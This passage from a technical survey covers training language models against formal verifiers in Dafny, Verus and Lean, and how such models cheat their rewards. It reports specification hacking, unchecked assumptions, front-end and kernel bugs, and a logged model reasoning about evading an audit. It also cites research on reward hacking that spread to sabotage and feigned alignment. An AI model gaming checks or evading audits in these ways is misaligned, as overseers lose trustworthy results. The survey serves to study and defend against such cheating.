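A model might improve by learning patterns specific to one benchmark. To check for this, Ma and colleagues tested the trained models on verified versions of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, in three languages. They had not used these exercises in training or to choose checkpoints, so the results don't have the selection problem described above.

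| Test | Trained on | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in Dafny | Dafny | 67.9% → 92.4% | 54.5% → 70.0% |
| HumanEval in Nagini | Nagini | 40.7% → 54.4% | 23.1% → 36.4% |
| HumanEval in Verus | Dafny | 17.2% → 36.6% | 9.5% → 13.1% |

The Verus result is the most interesting because the model had trained with a different language and a different verifier. The number of code generation tasks it solved rose from 16 to 34 out of 93, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in annotation repair was only three tasks out of 84 and could easily be due to chance.

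Some skill at proving seems to have carried over to Verus, but the new language remained a serious obstacle. In the Verus code generation test, the trained model succeeded much more often than before training when it produced a well-formed program. However, 70.4% of its turns contained no command that the environment could carry out, up from 51.0% before training, and it used up its turns in 91% of episodes. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to Rust and Verus syntax. These results support a more limited claim than their conclusion that the model learned a general way of working with a verifier.

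### Training a model to write specifications

Yan and colleagues reversed the task by giving models code and having them add the specification and the annotations needed for verification. They created most of their 20,000 programs by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate Python programs into Dafny and write reference specifications. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples and used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning with GRPO.

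The specification can't be frozen when the model's task is to write it. When Yan and colleagues rewarded models only for valid syntax and successful verification, the models learned to leave out difficult clauses. The verified rate rose, but the specifications got worse. Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Dafny checks that the new precondition accepts every input the reference accepts and that, for those inputs, the new postcondition allows only outputs the reference allows. Wang and colleagues made these two comparisons, among others, in Verus.

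In one example, a program subtracts 1 from `k` a total of `n` times. The reference specification requires `n > 0` and `k > n`, and guarantees only that the result is not negative. The model's specification requires `n >= 0` and `k >= 0`, and guarantees that the result equals `k - n`. It earns the reward because it allows more inputs and describes the result more precisely. The model can therefore improve on the reference, but if the reference is weak, a weak specification can also earn the reward.

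Yan and colleagues tested the models on DafnyComp, a set of 300 programs that combine several functions. The largest model produced specifications that verified for 14.0% of them, compared with 8.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 2.7% for the Claude model that wrote the training data. These rates are low, and the 2025 models used for comparison are now well out of date. The lasting result is that verification alone was a harmful reward for this task, and adding a second formal check mostly fixed the problem.

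### Training on problems the model invents

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of tasks by having a proposer model write new Verus specifications for a solver model to try to meet. The only feedback is whether the verifier accepts a program. The solver attempts each specification ten times, and the team fine-tunes it on the accepted programs, much like expert iteration for theorem provers.

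The solver's results also guide the proposer. A problem is easy if at least 80% of attempts succeed, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if none succeed. The proposer receives 12 labeled examples and a request for a new problem at a given level. It controls difficulty only roughly. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at supposedly easy problems and 36% at supposedly hard ones.

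The method starts from existing specifications but never uses human-written solutions. Wilf and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a single machine in about a day, starting from 274 specifications. They then tested it on two sets of Python exercises translated into Verus:

| Success on a single attempt | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, no training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
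| Expert iteration on the original problems | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| With invented problems | 25.3% | 16.2% |

On the 274 original problems, training on invented problems raised the rate from 34.5% to 65.6%. When the solver trained on all its attempts, without the verifier, the rate was 31.8%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 60.2%. Updating the solver often also helped. With a total of 1,000 invented problems, one round of training gave 21.0% and five rounds gave 42.3%.

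Wilf and colleagues chose not to use GRPO because Verus sometimes fails to prove a correct program, and GRPO would then make that program less likely. Their method ignores failed programs instead. The drawback is that the solver learns nothing directly from failures.

The paper describes the verifier's signal as impossible to exploit, which is true only in the sense that a program cannot pass without meeting its specification. The method filters out malformed specifications but does not test whether the rest describe a useful program. Weak specifications are still harmless as training material, as were AlphaProof's incorrect translations of math problems into Lean.

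### Making training data without training a model

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) used existing models without training them further. Given a specification, the models wrote the code, invariants and proofs together in Lean. The system's framework adds loops and mutable variables to Lean and generates proof obligations as Dafny does. An SMT solver tries each obligation first, and a language model writes Lean proofs for the ones that remain.

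In one version of the system, separate agents work on separate obligations. An agent that decides its obligation is impossible to prove can ask for a change to the code or the invariants. Changing the code can break the proof, but each invariant has a name, so the system can match old proofs to the new obligations and keep the ones that still work.

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best result on VERINA, 74.1%, with up to 16 attempts of 32 turns each. This figure includes 12 tasks whose specifications were provably impossible to satisfy. On a translated version of CLEVER, the same model solved 62.1%. Both results came from a simpler version of the system, in which each agent worked alone. The version with separate agents verified heapsort, a fairly difficult sorting algorithm, but it needed 357 agents, and people had first divided the algorithm into three parts and specified each one.

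Gloeckle and colleagues found that in some early successes, the model had copied the specification instead of writing an algorithm. One specification defined the right answer with a Lean expression that counts the numbers below a threshold, and the model's program returned the same expression, with a valid proof. After the team told models not to do this and had another language model check for it, GPT-5's success rate on VERINA fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that their system could produce large training sets of verified code. Those sets would need the same check, or models trained on them would learn to copy the specification.

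The four projects solve different problems, so their success rates are not comparable:

| | Model trained | Given | The model writes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | Specification | Code and annotations | 66.1% → 93.5% on DafnyBench |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.5 to 14 billion | Code | Specification and annotations | 8.3% → 14.0% on DafnyComp |
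| Wilf and colleagues | 3 billion | Starting specifications | New specifications, code and annotations | 11.0% → 25.3% on MBPP |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | None | Specification | Code, annotations and Lean proofs | 74.1% on VERINA |

### Where the density comes from

Ma and colleagues say that verifiers are a dense source of reward because their output includes reasons for each decision. Dafny's output is a list of errors, and the usefulness of the reward depends on how people turn that list into a score. When all categories had equal weight, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case.

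Even with the chosen weights, the score can rank a wrong program above a right one. In another logged episode, the model had to write a program to find the first pair of numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a given sum. Its first program started at both ends and moved inward, which works only if the array is sorted. One of its invariants required `i < j`, but the loop ended only when `i` was no longer less than `j`. Dafny assumes a loop's invariants when it analyzes the code after the loop, even if it has failed to prove them. Here the invariant contradicted the loop's exit condition, so Dafny could prove any postcondition.

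Dafny reported that the invariants were faulty. But the code-generation score counts only the obligations in the original specification, and the model had added these invariants itself, so the wrong program scored 1.0. The model later wrote a correct program without invariants, which scored 0.67 until the proof specialist completed it.

GRPO can magnify such an error. If seven episodes score 0.67 and one scores 1.0, the higher-scoring episode gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only success under a binary reward. Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a small difference in partial credit can have as much influence as a real proof. This partly supports Yang's warning against partial credit, although the wrong program would still score lower than any complete proof in the same group.

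The graded reward nevertheless beat the binary one by 22.5 points at code generation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every episode fails. Such groups would be rare if every task had the average success rate of 66.1%, since about 96% of groups of eight would then contain both successes and failures. Their explanation works if the model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. The two rewards also differed in more than partial credit, since the binary one gave 0 to both cheating and honest failure. A run with the penalties but no partial credit would show how much each contributed.

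Partial credit also has limits, because it cannot help a model that never produces a better attempt to reward. On SWE-Proof annotation repair, the largest model rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, but the models with up to 14 billion parameters never exceeded 3.4% with the same reward.

Wilf and colleagues got a useful training signal from the verifier's pass-or-fail verdict by changing the problems rather than the scoring. Their proposer targets a range of difficulty so that the solver succeeds often enough to learn. AlphaProof's scheduler did much the same for theorems. Developers therefore create a denser training signal on top of the verifier, either by scoring its error messages or by choosing suitable tasks. The verifier guarantees only the verdict, and a partial score can be wrong even when every error message it is based on is correct.

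## How models in training cheat a verifier and how to prevent it

A model cheats a verifier when it earns the reward without doing the intended task. The word implies nothing about intent, since reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behavior more likely, wanted or not. Cheating takes three forms:

| How the model gets the reward | Example with `Find` | Would a verifier free of errors stop it? |
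|---|---|---|
| It changes the question or exploits a weak one | Deletes the postcondition about earlier positions, or always returns the array's length when that postcondition is missing | No |
| It assumes what it should prove | Tells Dafny to accept the claim about earlier positions without proof | No |
| It relies on an error in the checking software | Submits a faulty proof that the software reports as correct | Yes |

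A perfect checker would stop only the cheating that relies on software errors. Dafny's `assume` command, for example, is a deliberate feature that lets engineers postpone part of a proof, so whoever builds the training environment has to ban it. Comparing a submission with the original task reveals a deleted postcondition, but not one that was missing from the start.

### Specification hacking in Dafny

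Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny versions of 618 programming exercises and used another 265 for validation. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The reward was also 0 if the program changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used the most obvious ways to switch verification off.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 training steps. This reward includes credit for programs that only compiled, so it can exceed the verified rate. If every unverified program earned 0.1, the verified rate *v* would satisfy *v* + 0.1 × (1 − *v*) = 0.581, which gives 53.4%. The verified rate at that point was therefore between 53.4% and 58.1%. Before training, it may have been zero. By step 500, the training reward had reached 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539.

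Tan then read the logged programs for five validation exercises and found that they had become short and repetitive. One exercise, Cowbell Packing, had a specification that required only a result of at least zero. The model wrote a one-line program:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  // SPECIFICATION
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)
  ensures result >= 0              // the only demand on the answer
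{
  // IMPLEMENTATION
  result := 0;
}
```

Another exercise asked for the area of a farm that remained usable. Its specification defined a function that computed the answer, and the model simply called it:

```
method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(a, b)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
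}
```

Tan counts both programs as specification hacking. The cowbell program gives wrong answers. The farm program copies the function in its specification, so it is right whenever that function is right. A user could accept it, but the model got full marks without working out an algorithm. Gloeckle and colleagues found the same kind of copying in Lean.

Third, the credit for compiling led the model to drift toward templates that compiled but proved nothing. GRPO worsens this because when only one program in a group compiles and none verifies, that program gets the same advantage as a lone verified program would.

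Five exercises are too few to show how common the hacking was, but the filter Tan applied next gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of these, 1,149 passed. Of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection used in the first experiment, 196 passed, though some of the others may have been rejected only for being too easy.

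Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. The 7-billion-parameter model's validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. Tan's summary reports the final 0.097 as a verified rate of 9.7%. However, a model whose programs all compiled but all failed verification would score 0.1, so the real rate may have been far lower.

Tan then trained a model with 30 billion parameters that could attempt each task up to four times and see Dafny's error messages between attempts. After training, its verified rate was 31.1%. Tan presents this as an improvement from 9.7%, but the two runs differed in model size, reward, number of attempts and measure of success. Tan acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiple turns. The larger model's own rate before training, 5.4%, is a better baseline.

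Little of that gain came from learning to repair proofs. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 verified programs succeeded on the first attempt. In about half of the training episodes that began with a failure, the model's later edits shrank to almost nothing.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-known case of a prover benefiting from a software error. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) counted at least three invalid proofs among the system's published results. One was for a miniF2F problem, and two were for Putnam problems, both by the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model.

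Each proof contained an unfinished step. Lean normally reports such steps, but these triggered a bug in its front end, the part that reads a file and prepares theorems for the kernel. The front end dropped the theorem without reporting the gap. DeepSeek's check apparently relied on the front end's messages, so it counted the absence of an error as success.

The theorem never reached the kernel, so the kernel made no error, and rerunning it on everything in the compiled file would have found nothing wrong. Rute points out that asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

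*LeanTree* (2025), a paper about proof-search software, suggests that the bug may explain why DeepSeek's small model beat the 671-billion-parameter version on certain problems. DeepSeek's paper had described this result as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model may have learned to use the bug while the large one did not, which is plausible but unproven. Rute also noted that the model might have treated the faulty step as legitimate in its reasoning.

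The effect on the published scores was small. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by less than a percentage point. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) confirms that the three proofs are invalid and reports that Lean's developers have fixed the bug, which affected versions before 4.20.

### Why false proofs collect on hard problems

Even if a checker rarely accepts false proofs, they can make up most of the proofs it accepts on problems that the model seldom solves correctly. If a share *h* of attempts are valid proofs and a share *f* are false proofs that the checker accepts, then *f* / (*h* + *f*) of the accepted proofs are false.

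| Honest proofs, per attempt | False acceptances, per attempt | Share of accepted proofs that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |

The first three rows differ only in the difficulty of the problem; the checker is equally reliable in each. In the last row, the checker makes a tenth as many errors, but half of the proofs it accepts on the hardest problem would still be false.

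Training makes this worse. In expert iteration, the model learns to imitate its accepted proofs. If it imitated them perfectly on the hardest problem in the third row, its acceptance rate would rise from 0.11% to 100%, and 91% of its proofs would be false. A single trick can also earn reward on many problems, while most correct proofs are useful only for similar theorems.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Meituan, describes a Lean training run in which this kind of cheating came to dominate. Around step 80, the share of training attempts that passed jumped. The team's checks had required the final theorem to match the original but let the model edit everything around it. The team found nine types of cheating, including some that changed the meaning of terms in the theorem, some that added assumptions, and others that kept Lean from properly checking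 part of the file.

The team wrote a stricter check that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, and then restarted training from step 80. It tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that passed | Old reward, step 100 | Stricter reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own check | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also a check that the theorem was unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
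| Also the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

With the old reward, 71% of the proofs that passed the first two checks failed the strict one. The model with the stricter reward produced 499 proofs that passed every check, compared with 286 for the model with the old reward, so cheating had reduced the number of genuine proofs as well as inflating the score. Cheating also continued after it was no longer rewarded. Sixteen steps after the restart, 29% of the proofs that passed the first two checks still failed the strict one.

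Repeated attempts cause the same issue when researchers test a finished prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got its best miniF2F score when allowed 8,192 attempts per problem. If a checker wrongly accepted one attempt in 10,000, a problem that the model could never solve would still have a 56% chance of counting as solved. This assumes that errors are equally likely on every problem, but a particular bug may help on some problems and not on others.

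### Removing weak tasks

Developers have to deal with weak specifications before training, because a program that exploits one doesn't break any rule that an automatic check could enforce. AlphaProof could tolerate many faulty translations because proving the wrong theorem still takes valid mathematics. A weak program specification is more harmful because it can let the model pass verification without solving the programming problem.

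Tan's filter removed many such tasks, but these easy tasks had supplied many of the successes that GRPO needs, so filtering made the reward scarcer as well as more meaningful. Scores fell afterwards, which doesn't prove that the hacking stopped, because the remaining tasks were also harder. The filter relied on a language model's ratings, and Tan deliberately allowed specifications that gave away a little of the solution.

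Automatic tools can prove that some Lean tasks are defective. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such tools on 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems. The tools raised 4,833 warnings and certified 398 defects, such as false theorems and theorems with contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable, so a prover can solve such a problem without doing the intended mathematics. Many problems appear in several versions, so these counts are not error rates.

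The tools cannot tell whether a consistent statement matches the original problem, though tests with deliberately wrong answers can expose some mismatches.

### Freezing the question

When a task includes the specification, the environment can require the model to return it unchanged. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from each submitted program and compare it with the original, clause by clause. The model may reformat clauses or reorder independent ones, but it may not weaken a postcondition or add a precondition, because either would make the task easier.

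On DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of early submissions failed the integrity audit, depending on the model's size, mostly because the model had rewritten the specification despite instructions not to. The failure rate fell in every DafnyBench run and was close to zero for the largest model by the end.

The comparison must also include every definition that affects the specification's meaning. Meituan's original check left some out. Nearly all of the cheating model's proofs kept the theorem's wording, but many changed something else in the file that the theorem depended on.

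Freezing the specification doesn't help if it was weak to begin with. Tan's reward already rejected programs with altered preconditions or postconditions, and the model still got full reward on the cowbell exercise without changing the specification. Freezing also isn't possible when the model has to write the specification itself, as in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

### An audit that overrules the verifier

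The second half of Ma and colleagues' audit searches for constructs that make a verifier accept a claim without proof, such as unchecked assumptions, axioms, and instructions to skip part of a program. The audit ignores any that were in the original task. If the model added one, the penalty applies regardless of the verifier's result.

One logged episode shows why the audit's result has to override the verifier's. The model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy, then added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. Without the audit, the model would have received the full bonus. On the next turn, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

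That episode also points to the audit's main weakness. The search for unproved assumptions depends on a list of forbidden constructs, and a model may find one that isn't on the list, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing specifications is more dependable because the environment contains an exact reference for the right answer.

In the largest model's runs, audit failures fell to almost zero. This is good evidence that the model stopped using the methods on the list, but weaker evidence that it stopped cheating altogether, because the failure rate came from the same audit and would not include cheats the audit missed. An independent check of the accepted programs could show whether the model was still cheating.

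A penalty also doesn't fix the faulty task. In the logged episode, the model could not have earned the full reward without cheating, so removing the impossible task would have been better than punishing the shortcut.

### Strengthening the checker

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available checks in the training reward. They also advise developers to run a corrected version of Lean and inspect the axioms each proof relies on. Corrections can be slow to reach training systems. Meituan's 2026 report describes a server running Lean 4.15, which is older than the version that fixed the DeepSeek bug.

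Strict checks take more time, and a training run may need millions of them. In a forum discussion about the DeepSeek case, Rute proposed using a fast checker for ordinary training attempts and a more thorough one at regular intervals and for published results. This would save compute, but a model could exploit an error for some time before the thorough check caught it. Another participant, GasStationManager, recommended the safest possible checking from the start, because discovering the problem late in a long run would be worse than the slowdown from stricter checks.

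GasStationManager and Rute also disagreed about whether better software would be enough. GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that any checker may contain errors and that training rewards a model for finding them without alerting anyone. Rute replied that a small amount of heavily inspected code, backed by independent checkers, should make such discoveries rare. The known cases mostly support Rute. DeepSeek's and Meituan's models both bypassed the kernel without exploiting an error in it, and a more careful pipeline would have stopped them. GasStationManager's concern is stronger for proofs that rely on compiled code, because they require trust in much more software than the kernel.

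Developers can detect errors in a checker by including false theorems in the training set as canaries. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has an error. Developers can also include a theorem and its negation and watch for accepted proofs of both. AlphaProof already tries to prove and disprove its training statements, so a system like it could use this second test with little extra work.

Canaries will miss some errors. Rute pointed out that a model may not seriously attempt an obviously false theorem. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may select models that cheat only on other problems.

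Developers can also look for errors in the reward checker before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means giving it many unusual inputs to see whether it accepts any wrong answers. This avoids the expense of training a model to find the same flaws.

Experiments with ordinary checkers suggest that searching for exploits is worthwhile. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used three frontier models to look for ways to cheat on popular tests of AI agents. It confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks (53%) in the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0. It also found that blocking one exploit could leave others open, so the search has to continue after each fix. These tasks did not use formal verifiers, so the 53% rate is weak evidence of how often models could cheat Lean or Dafny.

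*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage more directly by training models against verifiers that were too lenient. The task involved rules written as code, so an exact reward was available for comparison. In every replication, the model trained with a lenient verifier earned a lower true reward than the model trained with the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most replications.

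### Reading what the model wrote

Someone still has to inspect the results, because automatic defenses work only against problems their designers anticipated. Tan discovered specification hacking by reading programs. Meituan's team investigated because its pass rate rose too quickly. DeepSeek's invalid proofs were discovered only after publication.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare cheating. If 5% of accepted proofs are false, a sample of 20 contains none of them 36% of the time. Reading accepted proofs of problems the model rarely solves is more efficient. When 91% of those proofs are false, a sample of two includes at least one false proof about 99% of the time. This assumes the reader can recognize a false proof, which is not always easy when an automatic prover wrote it.

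AI models can help read proofs, but their judgments need checking too. GasStationManager gave one of DeepSeek's invalid proofs to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both identified the faulty step. But o3 also reported errors that did not exist, and both models rejected a second proof that was valid. Later models would probably do better, but an AI reader is still more useful for choosing which proofs a person should examine than for replacing the checker.

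A model's written reasoning can also reveal cheating, as it did in the episode Ma and colleagues logged. Using that reasoning in the reward is risky. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research showing that penalizing reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it, so their audit judges only the submitted program.

### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

Cheating can spread quickly from one training problem to others, as it did in Meituan's run. More seriously, a model rewarded for cheating may start to misbehave in unrelated ways.

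In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on ordinary coding tasks during training also began to sabotage code for safety research and to pretend to share its developers' aims. The tasks used conventional test scripts, so the result does not directly concern formal verifiers. Ma and colleagues also mention controlled experiments in which reward hacking emerged and generalized. One of these used Countdown-Code, an environment that, according to *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, lets researchers distinguish the reward a model receives from its real success.

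Tan and Meituan's team studied cheating only on the training tasks, so their results don't show whether cheating a formal verifier has wider effects on a model's behavior. In Anthropic's experiment, when the model was told that cheating was acceptable, it continued to cheat, but most of its other misbehavior disappeared. The wider effects seem to depend on whether the model learns to do something it has been told not to do.

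If the same is true of formal verifiers, returning 0 for the cowbell exercise is probably fairly harmless, because the program met the only requirement the model was given. Looking for a new wording of a forbidden assumption is more worrying. If an audit catches only some of these attempts, training could reward a model for getting better at evading it.

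## How to check a proof from an untrusted author

People who receive a proof from an AI system usually can't tell whether the system's training rewarded cheating, so they have to check the proof itself. How much checking a proof needs depends on its author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes but are trying to write a valid proof, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

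Lean files need particular care because they can contain programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean reads the file. Some can change how Lean interprets the rest of the file or alter other files on the computer. Mathematicians use this feature to add notation and automation, but it makes building a stranger's proof about as risky as running a stranger's software.

### From check marks to comparator

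During ordinary work, Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They rule out unfinished steps in that proof and honest bugs in the tactics that produced it. But the user still has to trust everything the theorem builds on:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry      -- unfinished, and false
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper     -- gets the blue check marks

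#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The proof of `result` is complete if `helper` is true, so `result` gets the check marks. The second check, the command `#print axioms`, lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Here the list includes `sorryAx`, which Lean inserts wherever a proof is missing. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the list contains any other axiom, the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

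Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this second check matters. In September, the security company produced a very short, bogus proof of the theorem that had both check marks beside it. The proof used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel repeat the calculation. This saves time but adds the compiler to the trusted base. For one text-handling function, the compiled code disagreed with the function's logical definition, which made it possible to derive a contradiction and, from that, any statement.

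Listing the axioms showed that the proof relied on a fourth one beyond the standard three. Its name differed from the one that the Lean Language Reference gives for native evaluation, so rejecting every axiom outside the standard three is safer than searching for names known to be bad.

The third check is to replay the proof with lean4checker, a tool that reads the files Lean saved when it built the project and runs their contents through the kernel again. This catches programs that add a theorem without a kernel check, and bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has checked. However, the tool assumes that the saved files are well formed, and a determined attacker could corrupt them. The attacker's code may also have run during the build, and if it has taken over the computer, later checks on that computer provide little assurance.

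For proofs that may be malicious, Lean's developers recommend a fourth tool, comparator. According to Lean's *Comparator*, they first built it to judge AI entries in a series of mathematics competitions, and their public leaderboard of difficult theorems now uses it too. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem in one file, and the untrusted author supplies another:

```
-- Challenge.lean, written by the person who wants the proof
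import Mathlib
theorem example_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := sorry

-- Solution.lean, supplied by the untrusted author
import Mathlib
theorem example_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  have h : n * n + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

Comparator then takes five steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment where programs can read the computer's files but write to almost none of them.
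2. It exports the theorems and proofs as plain data, which cannot run.
3. It checks that the two theorems match, along with every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has allowed.
5. It passes the exported proof through the kernel.

The third step matters because two theorems can look the same but mean different things. If the author's file redefined `Even` so that every number counted as even, the theorem's wording wouldn't change, but it would be trivially true. Meituan's prover learned tricks like this during training.

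Even then, the user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and the statement in the challenge file. The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware. The user must also not have built the author's file beforehand, because building it could have altered the challenge. This condition is easy to break by accident.

Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Both kernels must then accept a proof, so the user needs only one of them to be correct.

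Some challenges leave a definition for the author to fill in, and these need a human judge. One example from Lean is a challenge to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The author is supposed to define the answer as "true" or "false" and prove that it is correct. Instead, the author could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, much as Dafny accepted the farm program that called the function in its own specification.

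### The soundness bugs of 2026

All four checks rely on the kernel, so a soundness bug there can make all of them unreliable. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with expert guidance, found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant, but none in Lean's official kernel. That month, de Moura argued that checking proofs with independent kernels makes such a bug very unlikely to let a false proof through. The proof would have to exploit a flaw in every kernel that checked it.

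Newer models soon found bugs in Lean's kernel as well. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to fake a proof. Comparator was safe because it passes only exported data to the kernel.

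The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof had no gaps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was false. It exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of one complicated kind of data type. Kumar used the disproof to help launch a company built on Candle, a rival proof checker that he co-wrote and that comes with its own proof of correctness.

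According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could fool comparator.

The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and a fix was already available. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these.

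The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. The Collatz bug and one other could mislead people who used comparator with only the official kernel.

On August 21, Lean's developers fixed three more errors, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models and reported. Two were in the kernel. The third was a memory error in the software that runs the kernel, and an attacker could exploit it only on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also reports that some of Lean's Linux releases had included an old version of an outside arithmetic library that could give wrong answers in rare cases.

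The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three errors OpenAI found require deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from strangers and hardly at all to mathematicians who check their own work. They also matter to anyone who uses Lean to reward a model during training.

### How much a second kernel helps

The Collatz case counts partly against de Moura's argument, because one false proof got past two kernels written by different people in different languages. But the proof relied on two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught it. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both kernels up to date.

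One of the August errors is stronger evidence against the argument. The official kernel sometimes failed to detect a malformed statement, and a false proof that exploited this also passed nanoda. The two kernels seem to have had the same flaw, so updating nanoda would not have helped until its developers knew about the problem.

Carneiro wrote a third kernel, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself so that people could prove theorems about it. Unlike nanoda, it shared the Collatz bug, because its code for those data types is ported from the official kernel. Lean's developers believe it did not have the August error that nanoda shared.

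| False proof exploiting | Official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data type check (Collatz, July) | Accepted | Accepted by an old version only | Had the same bug |
| Malformed statements (August) | Accepted | Accepted | Believed unaffected |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons (August) | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |
| Memory error (August) | Could accept on large machines | Unaffected | Not reported |

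Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second kernel. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a way past each of two kernels. If their errors are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000. If the second kernel shares a fifth of the first one's errors, the chance rises to about 1 in 500:

0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.002

A fifth roughly matches what has been observed so far. The release notes from July to September describe five errors that could mislead someone checking an untrusted proof with the official kernel, and nanoda shared one of them. Five is a very small sample, and it includes only errors that somebody found and reported. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets past each kernel by luck, but an attacker who knows of a flaw in each can combine those flaws in one proof, as Kumar's proof did.

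De Moura's argument therefore works well for accidental errors. A second kernel also makes it considerably harder for a model that searches for flaws to get a bad proof accepted, but calling this "very unlikely" with two kernels was too strong.

### Repairs, tests and verified kernels

Lean's developers have repaired reported bugs quickly. The Collatz fix took an hour. They fixed the memory problem behind Trail of Bits' bogus proof within 90 minutes of the report, although the rest of the repair took five days. A fix protects only people who install it, and it doesn't expose false proofs that people have already accepted, so important proofs need rechecking after each soundness fix. Rechecking a saved export takes only computer time.

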